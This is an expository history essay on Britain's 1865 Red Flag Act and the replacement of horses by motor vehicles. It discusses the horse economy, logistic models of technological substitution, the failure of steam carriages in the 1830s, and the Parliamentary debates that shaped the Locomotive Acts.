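# The Red Flag Act and the Replacement of Horses by Motor Vehicles

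## The horse economy and how replacement is measured

The Red Flag Act is the common name of the Locomotive Act of 1865, a British law that made engines on public roads travel at walking pace behind a person on foot. In the popular story, the carriage trade and the railway companies feared a rival and pressed Parliament for the law, which held back the motor vehicle in Britain for three decades. This version appeared in a September 2025 column in The Times, republished on the website Human Progress, with the claim that the Act "certainly stunted any early car industry". An American law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), reports the further charge that the delay lost Britain its early lead over France, Germany and the United States.

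The replacement of horses by motor vehicles raises the questions of how quickly a new technology displaces an incumbent and how much policy affects the timing. An incumbent is the established technology and the firms, workers and animals that depend on it. The horse economy was still growing. Horses did more work in Britain and the United States in 1900 than in 1800, in large part because of steam power.

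### The work horses did

The historian David Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, places the peak of horse transport in Britain, then the most industrialised country in the world, in the early twentieth century. The usual estimates go back to F. M. L. Thompson's *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense* (1976). According to *A horse-drawn society* (2008), a historian's summary of the subject, the number of horses in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901, while the number hauling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000. The total number of British transport horses therefore rose from 264,000 to about 1.17 million, a little more than a fourfold increase.

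Estimates of the number of horses are rather loose. The government's yearly returns covered only horses on farms of more than an acre. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, when a member of Parliament asked how many horses Great Britain had in 1913, the Minister of Agriculture could give full counts only for 1917, 1920 and 1924. Figures for London differ by about a third. The Victorian Web gives 200,000 horses in 1900, while W. J. Gordon, in an 1893 account on the website Victorian London, estimated one horse for every fourteen people in the county, which gives 300,000 for a population of some 4.2 million. Either figure is a large increase from the roughly 11,000 horses London had in 1800.

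The number of farm horses also grew, but far more slowly. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 939,693 working farm horses in 1871 and 1,089,418 in 1901. If Thompson's estimates are roughly right, by 1901 about as many horses worked in transport in Britain as in agriculture.

In towns, horses pulled carts, cabs, private carriages and omnibuses. Each omnibus needed eleven horses a day. Omnibus passengers were mostly middle class. A survey of how Londoners got to work in 1854, reproduced in *A horse-drawn society*, found that 88,000 used omnibuses, 52,000 used their own or hired carriages, 54,000 took suburban trains and 400,000 walked.

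The American numbers are larger. The census counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910, according to The Victorian Web. Most lived on farms, but the historian Joel Tarr estimates in American Heritage's *Urban Pollution-Many Long Years Ago* that American cities held between 3 and 3.5 million horses at the start of the twentieth century. Manhattan had 130,000 in 1900, according to The Henry Ford's *Horse-Drawn Vehicles in the City*. Teams pulled heavy drays, and single horses delivered ice and milk door to door. On one day in 1885, an engineer at Broadway and Pine Street in New York counted 7,811 horse-drawn vehicles passing.

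Many people lived off this traffic without driving a cart. By Tarr's count, New York and Brooklyn had 427 blacksmith shops, 262 wheelwrights, 249 carriage and wagon businesses and 290 dealers in saddles and harness in 1880. Farmers grew the feed, and Edgerton estimates that when farm horses were most numerous, about a third of agricultural land in Britain and the United States went to their upkeep. Horses also created waste that affected everyone. Milwaukee's 12,500 horses produced 133 tons of manure a day in 1907, and New York's carters removed 15,000 dead horses from the streets in 1880.

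### Why railways needed more horses

Steam destroyed one kind of horse work almost at once. Before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, 22 regular coaches and about seven occasional ones ran between the two towns. According to the Annual Register's 1832 account, *The benefits of railways*, the coaches could carry 688 people a day in total, and the trains soon averaged 1,070. The journey took four hours by coach and an hour and three quarters by train, and the price of an inside seat fell from ten shillings to five. Of the 29 coaches running in early 1830, four were left a year later and one by 1833, and that one survived mainly by carrying parcels.

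Towns that depended on the coaches declined with them. Doncaster, where coaches on a main road changed horses, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, five years after the railway arrived. Property there lost 25 to 30 percent of its value. A forecast for the whole country based on Doncaster would have had horses nearly gone from British transport by mid-century.

That reasoning leaves out the journeys to and from the station. For most of the century, only horses could take passengers and goods there and back if the load was heavy or the distance was too far to walk. By making long journeys cheap, the railways created more of them, and each one added a short journey at either end. Thompson compared railways without carts and carriages to "stranded whales". In April 1839 George Sherman, one of the largest coach proprietors, already expected the new omnibuses and cabs to give horses as much employment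 as before. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type five years later, as one would expect if demand was growing faster than supply.

Economists call two goods *substitutes* when a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and *complements* when it increases that demand. The railway was a substitute for horses on long-distance roads and a complement to them around stations. A machine can be both, so its total effect on demand for horses depends on whether it creates more work for them than it takes away. In Britain, the new local work far exceeded the lost coaching work.

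American cities also used more horses as steam power spread. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia, the city at first kept steam engines out of its centre for fear of fire and explosions, so horses pulled railway cars from the city limits to the downtown depots. Horses also carried goods between the depots of unconnected lines. In 1872 *The Nation* observed that dependence on the horse had "grown almost pari passu [in step] with our dependence on steam". Eric Morris, in Access Magazine, found that the number of teamsters (drivers of horse-drawn wagons) in ten large American cities rose by 328 percent between 1870 and 1900, while the cities' population rose by 105 percent.

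It is harder to say how much of this growth the railways caused. Towns were expanding and people were becoming richer, which would have put more carts on the streets even with fewer trains. Edgerton attributes much of the growth to urbanisation and economic development. But the railway companies' own horses are hard to explain except as a complement to their trains. As late as 1924, the London, Midland and Scottish, the largest railway company in Britain, owned about 10,000 locomotives and about 10,000 horses, but just over 1,000 motor vehicles.

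The arrangement kept horses in work only as long as no machine could do the short haul. A motor lorry could collect goods from a station as well as a horse-drawn cart could, so it could replace the horse at either end of the rail journey.

### Shares, curves and takeover times

The railway took nearly all the passenger trade between Liverpool and Manchester in under three years, but the number of horses in British transport as a whole quadrupled over the following decades. Any figure for the speed of a replacement therefore depends on the market chosen. Technological substitution (the replacement of one way of doing a job by another) is usually measured by the new technology's share of the work, or of the equipment in use, in that market.

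Plotted over time, that share often follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears the whole market. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, traces their use for technological substitution to Edwin Mansfield in 1961 and to Fisher and Pry in 1971. In the form that Nebojsa Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, applied to horses and cars, the equation is

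f / (1 − f) = exp(at + b)

Here f is the new technology's share of the market, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and 1 − f is the old technology's share. The variable t is the time in years from any convenient starting date, and exp is the exponential function. The constant a sets the speed of replacement, because the ratio of new to old is multiplied by exp(a) each year. The constant b sets the curve's position in time, since the ratio equals exp(b) at t = 0. The two technologies have equal shares when at + b = 0, or t = −b/a.

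The same curve results if the share, f, rises each year in proportion to f × (1 − f). Growth is slow at the start, when there are few users to imitate, fastest when the share reaches one half, and slow again at the end, when few people are left to convert.

The takeover time is the number of years the new technology needs to go from 10 to 90 percent. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the equation into a straight line:

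ln[f / (1 − f)] = at + b

At 10 percent, the ratio of new to old is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. At 90 percent, it is 9. Between those two dates, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises by ln 9 − ln(1/9) = ln 81, or about 4.39. It rises by a each year, so the takeover time is about 4.39/a years. Arnulf Grübler uses this measure throughout *Time for a Change* (1996) and points out that the climb from 1 to 50 percent takes about as long.

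Suppose a town has 1,000 delivery vehicles, of which 10 percent are motor vans and the rest horse-drawn carts. Five years later, 25 percent are vans. The ratio of vans to carts has tripled from 1/9 to 1/3, so the growth rate a is ln 3 divided by 5, or about 0.22. The takeover time is 4.39/0.22, or about 20 years. If the curve holds, vans will make up half the total in year 10, three quarters in year 15 and 90 percent in year 20.

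The carts' share can fall while their number rises, however. If the town's trade doubled in those first five years, to 2,000 vehicles, its carts would have increased from 900 to 1,500 while their share fell from 90 to 75 percent. A carter there would have had little reason to think that carting was in decline.

The value of f also depends on whether it counts new purchases (the flow of sales) or everything in use (the stock). Owners tend to replace a vehicle when it wears out, so sales change first and the stock follows. In the invented town, suppose each vehicle lasts ten years and owners replace a hundred of the original thousand each year. If every buyer switched to vans today, nearly half of the vehicles on the street would still be carts five years later. Nakicenovic found a similar lag in the United States, where cars made up half of new road vehicles in 1914 and half of those in use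 in 1917. The lag grew to about six years by the end of the process. A law that changes what people buy will therefore affect the stock late, and a reader who looks only at stock figures may attribute the change to something else.

The length of the lag depends on how long the old equipment lasts. Grübler puts the working life of a horse at about ten to twelve years, much the same as a car's. But Tarr puts the life expectancy of the average streetcar horse at barely two years, and a company that replaced its horses that often could have phased them out quickly by not buying more.

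Grübler assembled 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States. The average takeover time was 41 years, with a standard deviation of 42, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. The most common values were between 15 and 30 years. Networks built across a continent tend to be slower. American canals took 31 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of their maximum length, and railways took 55.

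The equation for a fitted curve has no terms for prices, laws or people's resistance. Nakicenovic calls the model "phenomenological", meaning that it describes the pattern of replacement without deriving it from causes. *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (Mercure, 2012) models the speed of a substitution between two technologies as depending partly on the technologies' own timescales and partly on how strongly investors prefer one to the other. The data yield only a single number for the two combined, so a slow curve might reflect durable carts or reluctant buyers, and separate evidence about the buyers is needed to tell which.

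*Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) notes that a reliable estimate of a replacement's timescale requires data from beyond the curve's midpoint, by which time half the market has already switched. A curve fitted to a finished replacement, like that of the horse, therefore makes it look much more predictable than it did to people in its early years.

A law could lower the rate constant *a* and slow the replacement, or it could leave *a* unchanged and move the whole curve to a later date. It could also act before the new technology has a measurable share. Fisher and Pry assumed only that a substitution runs to completion once it has reached a few percent, so their model does not cover the years before that point. In Britain, the 1865 Act's flag and speed rules began and ended within those years. Judging the Act therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened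 without it, and the evidence has to come from other times and countries in which road engines faced different laws.

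## Steam carriages on British roads, 1820s to 1840s

Inventors began running steam carriages on ordinary British roads in the 1820s, four decades before the Red Flag Act. These were passenger vehicles that ran without rails, usually at about the speed of a fast stage coach. Several carried paying passengers in the 1830s, but nearly all had gone by 1840. The popular explanation is again that threatened interests used the law against a rival. New World Encyclopedia's *Sir Goldsworthy Gurney* describes the carriages of Gurney, the best-known inventor, as technically successful "until taxed out of existence". The tax was a toll charged by turnpike trusts, the local bodies that maintained main roads. The trusts worked under their own acts of Parliament, and around 1831 many of these acts set a far higher toll for steam carriages than for horse-drawn ones.

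### Gurney, Dance and Hancock

Goldsworthy Gurney, a Cornish surgeon, took out his first patent for a steam carriage in 1825 and set up a works near Regent's Park in London. In July 1829 he drove from London to Bath and back. According to the *Goldsworthy Gurney* entry in Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, he covered 84 miles of the return journey in ten hours including stops, or 8.4 miles an hour. The entry also gives an average of 14 miles an hour for the return journey, which cannot be right if Gurney's own, slower figure is. At Melksham a fair-day crowd threw stones and injured the stoker.

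Passengers on this carriage sat close to a boiler that worked at 70 pounds per square inch. After a magazine critic complained that the engine could "make mincemeat of the whole cargo", Gurney moved the engine to a separate vehicle, called a drag, which towed the passenger carriage. Sir Charles Dance, a retired army officer, bought three drags for £1,800 and ran them over the nine miles between Gloucester and Cheltenham.

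A paper by Michael Nix and Alistair Nicoll in Andrew Whyte's *The Gurney Steam Drag ‘The Lord of the Isles’ at Riverside Museum* (2026) quotes Dance's account of the service. The drags ran four times a day from 21 February to 22 June 1831, carrying nearly 3,000 people and covering nearly 4,000 miles. Trips took 55 minutes on average and often 45, which is 10 to 12 miles an hour. Dance acknowledged delays from defective boiler pipes but reported no injuries. His totals imply about 440 single trips, with about seven passengers on each. Passengers paid less than half the horse-coach fare, according to a letter from Dance's engineer, James Stone, on the website Songs from the Age of Steam.

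Walter Hancock ran steam coaches for longer. In 1831 he began running a ten-seat coach, the Infant, for hire between Stratford and London, and he later built several larger ones. They did 9 to 15 miles an hour on level road. John Agnew, a historian of road engines, cites a newspaper count of 42 trips between the City of London and Paddington and 116 between the City and Islington from mid-May to mid-June 1836. These 158 trips carried 2,980 passengers, or about 19 per trip. The service ran for more than five months, and Grace's Guide puts the season's total at 4,200 miles and 712 round trips.

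Hancock's steam service was the most successful of the period, but it was small. He had put all his carriages on the road, and together they covered at most 28 miles a day. Dance's three drags had covered about 33 miles a day.

### Tolls, stones and the coaching trade

Stone told Gurney in June 1831 that Cheltenham was "a very bad place to commence on". Farmers, coach owners, coachmen and stable boys all opposed the service, and whenever a carriage ran a few minutes late, rumours spread that it had blown up or broken down. Later that month the road's trustees had a deep layer of loose stones spread in a dip. One of the drags forced its way through twice and broke its rear axle four miles short of Cheltenham, which ended the service.

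The trustees' motives are uncertain. Francis Maceroni, who built steam carriages, blamed a conspiracy of coach owners, country gentlemen and magistrates. Nix and Nicoll also treat the stones as a deliberate part of a wider campaign. But the stones stopped horse-drawn coaches and wagons as well, which is odd if the aim was to protect them. Agnew suggests the trust may have feared damage to its road, or the loss of the horse tolls that paid for repairs.

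The tolls are better documented. Gurney gave a House of Commons committee the following examples, which the Northampton Mercury's *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages* printed in December 1831 as part of the committee's report. There were 20 shillings (s) in a pound and 12 pence (d) in a shilling.

| Road | Gurney's steam carriage | Horse-drawn coach | Steam toll as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool and Prescot | £2 8s | 4s | 12 |
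| Bathgate | £1 7s 1d | 5s | 5.4 |
| Totnes | £2 | 3s | 13.3 |
| Teignmouth and Dawlish | 12s | 2s | 6 |

Grace's Guide gives a steam toll of £2 for the Cheltenham district, against 2s for a horse-drawn carriage. Split among seven passengers, £2 comes to nearly six shillings each. Coaches between Liverpool and Manchester had charged about fourpence a mile for an inside seat, and at that rate the nine miles from Gloucester to Cheltenham would have cost about three shillings. Dance charged less than half the coach fare, so each passenger's share of the toll would have been around four times the fare he charged. No saving on horses could have covered that, and the toll would have effectively banned steam carriages wherever it was in force.

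Trustees could also obstruct a service without a steam toll. In July 1834 the engineer John Scott Russell began regular trips between Glasgow and Paisley in carriages that held 26 passengers and travelled at about 12 miles an hour. The road trustees demanded up to three shillings each time a carriage passed. Russell knew that the law entitled them to nothing, but he offered the highest rate for horse carriages to avoid a dispute. Heaps of broken stone then appeared on the road and smashed one carriage's wheel. On 29 July another carriage passed through the stones, and one of its wheels then collapsed. The boiler hit the ground and burst, and five people died. An inquiry blamed the wheel, and critics thought the maker had built it for elegance rather than strength. The stones and a weak wheel may both have contributed.

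### The select committee of 1831 and the relief bills

Gurney took his complaint to Parliament, where Colonel Torrens presented his petition in July 1831. Most of the members who spoke were sympathetic. Even Sir Matthew Ridley, who wanted steam to pay more than horses, called a proposed toll of 11s for steam against 2s for horses "preposterous". Hansard also records the arguments for charging steam carriages more. They had eight wheels on the road where a coach had four, and they escaped the heavy duty that horse coaches paid to the government. They also frightened horses, and Ridley had seen several accidents. Joseph Hume proposed that a select committee take evidence and report.

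The committee heard from Gurney and from leading engineers, including the road builders Thomas Telford and John McAdam. It accepted that steam carriages could average ten miles an hour with more than fourteen passengers, climb and descend hills safely, and weigh under three tons. It expected them to become faster and cheaper than horse-drawn coaches, and witnesses put the saving at between a half and two thirds. Steam's advantage grew with speed, because a horse loses pulling power faster than it gains pace, while an engine costs little more to run quickly than slowly. Gurney thought horses were cheaper below four miles an hour.

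The engineer John Macneill estimated that the hooves of a fast coach team did about three times as much damage to the road as the coach's wheels. A steam carriage needed no horses and could use wide tyres, so it ought to wear the road less than a coach and horses of the same total weight.

Parts of this evidence were weak. The carriages in use weighed from 2.65 to 4 tons, and most of that range exceeded the committee's figure of three tons. John Farey, the engineer who predicted that steam coaches would soon run at a third of the cost of stage coaches, had supplied the drawings for Gurney's first patent. The committee's members knew they were relying on interested parties. In the final part of their report, which the newspaper printed under the title *Rail Roads and Steam-Carriages*, they wrote that their belief about road wear rested "more on theory" than on practical experience.

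They therefore recommended that Parliament suspend the hostile local tolls for a three-year trial. During that time, a steam carriage for up to six passengers would pay the same toll as a carriage with two horses, and a larger one the same as a four-horse coach. The toll on each ton of goods would be the same as for a one-horse cart.

The Commons passed a bill to change the tolls, but the Lords rejected it. Gurney closed his works and sold the tools at a loss. Sir William Molesworth brought Gurney's case back to the Commons in April 1834. According to Hansard, he said farmers had reasoned that steam carriages would replace horses, demand for oats would fall, farmers would be ruined and rents would drop. A second committee put Gurney's losses at over £200,000. It recommended that Parliament repeal the tolls at once and either extend his patent by fourteen years or pay him at least £5,000.

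Another relief bill reached the Lords in 1836. The Marquess of Salisbury warned of accidents and wanted a select committee to hear people whose interests the bill might affect. According to Hansard, one petition against the bill came from a patentee of steam carriages. An earlier draft had limited boilers to a smaller size than the one on a carriage then running near London. The petitioner was probably Hancock, since almost nobody else was still running steam carriages there. The Lords sent the bill to a committee on 18 July, in the middle of Hancock's best season. Parliament was still legislating on tolls for road engines when it passed the Locomotive Act of 1861.

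### The case for suppression

David Beasley argues in *Who Really Invented the Automobile?* that the automobile ran well on English roads in the 1830s and that its opponents then suppressed it for 70 years. Much of the record fits this account. One service carried thousands of people at half the usual fare, but stones laid by the trustees wrecked it within four months. More than 50 local acts then imposed tolls that no operator could pay. A Commons committee examined the machines, found in their favour and asked for relief from the tolls, but the Lords refused.

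The tolls also deterred investors. In early 1831 John Ward, a retired East India Company official, offered Gurney £15,000 in three instalments for the Scottish rights to his patent, and planned to run six carriages between Edinburgh and Glasgow. Ward then declined to pay the first instalment, mainly because the new tolls "amounted in my opinion to a prohibition". Other contractors also withdrew. Gurney's patent dated from 1825 and had a fixed term, so each year of obstruction reduced its value.

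The steam carriages were unreliable, but the tolls of 1831 may be part of the reason they still broke down in 1834. New machines improve with use, and a builder with no fares or backers cannot pay for better boilers.

### Why the carriages failed

This argument holds only if the tolls were widespread and lasting. T. R. Nicholson examined them at length in *The Birth of the British Motor Car* (1982). *Steam Road Carriages of the 1830s* (Francis Evans, 1998) reports that Nicholson found some substance in Gurney's complaint and agreed that some tolls were punitive around 1831. But the problem shrank within a few years, and it did not exist on many major routes. The evidence is mixed even for 1831. According to Hansard, the sponsor of a Scottish toll bill told the Commons that August that the inventor himself had suggested its steam rates and that they were equal to those for horses, though the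 member for Glasgow disputed this for heavy goods.

The number of steam carriage builders fell as the tolls eased, which suggests that tolls were not the main obstacle. Tuomas Värjö (2009), in *Höyryvaunu* (Finnish for "steam carriage"), counts nine active builders in 1834, five in 1835 and only Hancock in 1836.

In 1833 a company with Telford as its chief engineer planned a steam service from London to Birmingham and Holyhead, along one of the best roads in the country. Some of its supporters also belonged to a steam-carriage lobby, 28 of whose 39 founders were members of Parliament. Some were landowners who hoped that machines would help British farming. The coach owners William Chaplin and Edward Sherman, who together ran nearly 200 routes, joined the trial trips and seem to have considered steam for their own lines. So neither landowners nor the coaching trade were united against steam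 carriages.

The company lacked a good enough carriage. It tested one of Dance's, which a respected engineering firm had rebuilt, and Värjö calls the result a complete disappointment. Telford and his colleagues still thought a London to Birmingham service was possible. But in their report, which J. F. Ptak (2018) reproduces, they assumed an engine "of greater power" and said the scheme would do better if part of the road were specially prepared. Telford died in 1834 and the company never opened a service. In Birmingham, the Heaton brothers had a contract for a carriage that could average ten miles an hour. After repeated trials in 1834 they could get no more than seven or eight, and gave up the contract.

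Evans concluded that the carriages were "simply not good enough technically" for the work. He discusses faults including leaking boiler tubes and broken crankshafts. A road engine needed a light boiler that made steam quickly, so Gurney heated water in narrow tubes, the lowest of which also served as the fire grate. Nobody could yet make seamless tubes, so his workmen rolled iron sheet and hammered the edges together, which left seams in the hottest part of the furnace. Farey warned that such tubes were likely to burn out. The crankshaft, which turned the push of the pistons into rotation, took every jolt from the road as well as the force of the engine, and engineers did not yet understand how repeated shocks make iron crack.

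A stronger engine would have been heavier, and weight was the other problem. Locomotives could be heavy because rails were smooth and hard and engineers kept the slopes gentle. On a road, a carriage of the same weight would sink into soft ground and stall on hills. Most builders had no gears to change the engine's pull, so a carriage that ran well on the flat might need horses to get it up a slope. A Glasgow newspaper reported that Gurney's own carriage had needed horses on its way from Edinburgh in 1831. That carriage had to stop for repairs soon after setting out. Its boiler burst in Glasgow in June, when people ran it against Gurney's orders, and badly scalded two boys.

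The best steam carriages stopped for water and fuel every 10 to 20 kilometres. Stage coaches changed horses about every 16 kilometres, and steam carriage operators planned their stops on the same pattern, which made the need for water less of a handicap. Routes still needed a supply of water, preferably clean. Russell gave up one of his possible routes between Edinburgh and Glasgow because it had too little water.

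Repair costs are harder to estimate, since the figures given to the 1831 committee were not based on years of running. Dance's service gives some indication of them. It made four trips a day of under an hour each, which one reliable engine could have handled, but Dance had three, at £600 each. Whyte notes that one advantage of the drag was that a spare could replace it when it broke down. An operator who needed that many spares had a large machinery expense on top of the fuel bill.

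The railways then drew investment and long-distance passengers away from steam carriages. Parliament had approved the line from London to Birmingham by 1833, and northern industrialists invested in railways, which could carry their goods. Steam carriages suited only passengers and relied on small investors. Reporters and the public began to compare the carriages with trains rather than with horses. Värjö thinks that the best road carriages of 1836 were more advanced than the best locomotives, given where each had started, but the carriages had a harder job and did it less reliably.

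Hancock gave up running steam carriages in London, which Whyte puts down to commercial reasons. Railways cannot explain it, because no line ran from the City to Islington or Paddington in 1836, and demand for short trips across town kept growing. Hancock's machinery was better than Gurney's, according to the Engineers and Mechanics Encyclopedia's *Railways* (1839), and he had twelve years of experiments behind him and plenty of passengers. He met some hostility, and in 1833 a court convicted an omnibus driver of deliberately damaging his carriage. The act for London's main roads also put a toll on steam carriages, based on the number of wheels, but he still ran there for years. Lower tolls might well have kept Dance's drags running past 1831 and brought Ward's carriages to the Edinburgh road. But neither man would have had a better machine than Hancock, who could not make a lasting business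 out of the short urban trips that horse omnibuses went on to serve for the rest of the century.

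## The Locomotive Acts of 1861 and 1865

Parliament wrote the Red Flag Act of 1865 for traction engines, which were heavy, slow, self-propelled steam engines that hauled loads along roads or drove farm machinery. Without special permission, they could be up to nine feet wide and weigh up to 14 tons. The first petrol cars came twenty years later. The Act was the second of three Locomotive Acts, passed in 1861, 1865 and 1878, that governed mechanically driven vehicles on British roads. It began as an attempt to solve a problem that the 1861 Act had created for farmers.

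### Traction engines and the Act of 1861

In 1857 a traction engine built to Boydell's patent hauled a train of loaded wagons 85 miles over English roads in three days. Most road engines, however, were used for farm work. Ploughing engines stood at the edge of a field and pulled a plough across it on a steel rope. Contractors owned these engines and moved them from farm to farm. An engine that could travel under its own power saved the cost of a team of horses to pull it.

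The preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861* noted that engines were "likely to become common" on the roads, and that many turnpike acts contained neither rules nor tolls for them. Other local acts still set higher tolls for steam engines than for horses. Engine companies therefore had their own reasons to want a new law, and the secretary of the Boydell company joined a delegation on the subject in 1859.

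The 1861 Act set tolls for engines on the same basis as tolls for horse-drawn traffic. It required at least two people to be in charge of each engine, and an additional person for a train of more than two wagons. The speed limit was 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns and villages. Engines had to consume their own smoke, carry lights at night and keep off suspension bridges. Any engine over seven feet wide or 12 tons in weight needed special permission.

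The immediate effect was to help the industry. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, a chapter of his history of the early British motor car, found that the number of road steamers grew faster once they had legal recognition and fair tolls. In August 1861 a new company offered the public £30,000 of shares in Boydell's patent, and its prospectus highlighted the equal tolls.

### Banning orders

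Section 5 of the Act let the Home Secretary ban engines from a district's roads for part of the day if they caused danger or inconvenience there. In a 2020 study of the law from 1861 to 1865, Agnew calls these prohibitions banning orders. They appeared in the London Gazette, the government's official journal, from April 1862. Agnew mapped their spread up to 1865, and Scotland had none.

Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, explained the procedure to the Commons in April 1865, according to Hansard. Local people complained, magistrates supported them, and Grey asked the county's chief constable to check the facts. He had never banned engines from a district altogether, but his orders generally let them travel only between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning. Grey thought the orders had pleased the inhabitants, but he accepted that engine owners and farmers had a reasonable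 complaint.

Grey told a deputation that he felt bound to make an order whenever the chief constable confirmed a complaint. A few determined people could therefore close the roads to every engine in their area. Agnew describes how a minority obtained an order at Eastry in Kent, reportedly with the chief constable's support. He found a similar case in the Leeds Mercury, which in February 1865 published doubts that the chief constable concerned had ever seen one of the engines.

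Where an order was in force, a ploughing engine could not use the road in daytime, even to get from one field to the next. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two traction engines, told the Lords it was very hard to get a machine into a field in the dark. His farms were five miles apart, and he said he would have to give up the engines if he could move them only between midnight and six. In a later debate, reported in Hansard, he said the police in Kent had threatened to fine anyone whose engine merely crossed a turnpike road by day.

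The orders did not cover the whole country. The Earl of Hardwicke said they had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable means of haulage, but he was arguing for their repeal. Wykeham Martin, a member of the Commons, said engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years and passed his own door day after day. Contractors' engines had to go wherever the work was, and an order in a single district could break up their route.

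### The terms of the 1865 bill

In February 1865 a deputation opposed to banning orders called on Grey. According to Agnew, its members included Thomas Aveling, who built traction engines at Rochester. A month later Holland, Sir Edward Dering and Sir John Hay introduced the bill that became the Red Flag Act. Its title in Hansard refers to further regulation of engines "for agricultural and other purposes".

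The bill would repeal section 5 of the 1861 Act, ending the Home Secretary's power to make banning orders. It would also raise the number of attendants from two to three, require one of them to go ahead of the engine, and cut the speed limits to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. The engine users' allies promoted the bill with these restrictions in it. Holland, who steered it through the Commons, moved the words requiring the attendant in front to go "on foot" so that he could keep a better lookout.

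Engine owners also gained two smaller concessions. The size limit rose from seven feet and 12 tons to nine feet and 14 tons. Ploughing engines could now work within 25 yards of a road, provided someone stood in the road to signal to the driver and help horses past. One member pointed out that without this change, farmers who ploughed with two engines would have to leave a 25-yard strip unploughed in every field beside a road.

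For a farmer or ploughing contractor, this was a good exchange. He had to pay a third attendant, but the lower speed limit made little difference because heavy engines were slow anyway. The Boydell engine of 1857 had covered about 28 miles a day, which takes seven hours at 4 miles an hour. Kinnaird's engines could travel the five miles between his farms in an hour and a quarter, in daylight.

Builders of light, fast vehicles did much worse. Commercial Motor, a trade magazine, later wrote that light, high-speed traction engines had appeared in the 1850s and that the 1865 Act "wiped out these prospects". Only a few private road steamers existed, but some of them worked. The Earl of Caithness had driven one 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats, and said he had not frightened a single horse. A limit of 4 miles an hour made such a vehicle almost useless for passengers.

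### The sixty yards and the flag

The bill as printed required a man to walk at least sixty yards ahead of the engine. Members argued about this distance at length when the Commons considered the bill in committee on 26 April 1865. Fellowes wanted a hundred yards. Sir William Miles replied that the driver would often be unable to see a man that far away, and Bentinck preferred to have him immediately in front of the engine. Sir Baldwin Leighton thought that unless the law compelled the man to go ahead, he would spend most of the journey talking to the man on the engine.

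Sir John Shelley proposed changing "less" to "more", so that the man would walk at most sixty yards ahead instead of at least sixty. The Commons agreed by 90 votes to 32. Fellowes then moved to replace sixty with a hundred, but members voted by 73 to 35 to keep sixty. Henley joked that the man would need a string round his wrist to stop him from straying too far and falling into the hands of informers.

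Some members thought the bill too generous to engines. Greenwood tried to stop it at its third reading on 15 May. According to Hansard, he said many roads were too narrow for engines and too weak to stand the wear. The Commons passed the bill anyway.

When the Lords debated the bill on 26 May, the main complaint was again that it did too little to control engines. According to Hansard, the Earl of Carnarvon said that it removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the 1861 Act, above all the Home Secretary's power to restrict engines wherever they were dangerous. He argued that the man in front was a poor replacement, because "not more than sixty yards" allowed him to walk only five or ten yards ahead, too close to prevent an accident. Carnarvon also thought that a nine-foot engine would leave no room to pass on a narrow road, and that the £5 penalty was too small. Viscount Melville had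 considered asking the House to reject the bill. The Lords sent it to a select committee.

The bill still did not require a flag. Carnarvon described the man in front as signalling by hand to people on the road and to the driver. The Act that became law on 5 July required him to walk "not less than" sixty yards ahead and to carry a red flag constantly displayed. Both changes therefore came between 26 May and 5 July, most likely in the Lords select committee.

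The committee's membership supports this. Kinnaird complained on 12 June that most of the peers on the proposed list had spoken against the bill or privately opposed it, and that someone had removed names he had added with Hardwicke's agreement. Carnarvon denied packing the committee but called the bill "a dangerous measure". The Lords added several of Kinnaird's names the next day. Carnarvon stayed on the committee, and the new wording exactly met his objection about the distance.

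The flag probably followed from that change. Miles had warned that a driver might not see a man a hundred yards away, and even at the new minimum of sixty yards, a hand signal might not be enough to stop an engine. A red flag was easier to see. On this reading, peers who wanted stricter control of engines added the flag, the Act's best-known rule, at a late stage, while the requirement for a man to walk ahead came from the engine users' side.

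### Who lobbied for the Act

The Independent reported on the Act's 150th anniversary in 2015 that the law had followed "intense lobbying from horse-drawn carriage operators and the public railway industry". The article named no company, petition or meeting. Emilio Kyprianou, then a law student, repeated the claim on an Open University blog and added that the railway and stagecoach trades feared that the car would replace them. The petrol car did not exist in 1865, so they could not have feared it. The blog's footnotes cite The Independent and two histories of the motor industry. One of these, Kenneth Richardson's *The British Motor Industry 1896–1939*, came out in 1977, 112 years after the Act.

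The records from 1865 show engine owners and farmers lobbying against banning orders. Their deputation met the Home Secretary, and three MPs then brought in a bill that ended his power to issue them. Aveling later published a 32-page guide to the new law for owners and drivers. In the 1865 debates, speakers on both sides discussed what farmers needed and what the public would tolerate, but none argued that engines would take business from railways or coaches.

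The railway companies also had little reason to fear these machines. An engine that pulled a plough or a few wagons at walking pace did not compete with trains for passengers, and it could bring goods to a station. Horse hauliers had more reason to worry. Caithness told the Lords that haulage by engine cost a tenth as much as haulage by horse. But anyone who wanted engines off the roads, as Carnarvon and Melville did, had good reason to oppose the bill, because the banning orders were already keeping engines off for most of the day.

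A railway director could have lobbied a member of the Lords committee in private, and such lobbying often leaves no trace in debates. The flag and the longer distance appeared at the stage when this pressure would have worked. But Kinnaird, who was openly accusing people of unfairness at that stage, did not mention the railways. He blamed the Conservative peers opposite, who called themselves the "farmers' friends", and said that one peer had threatened to evict any tenant who used an engine near a road.

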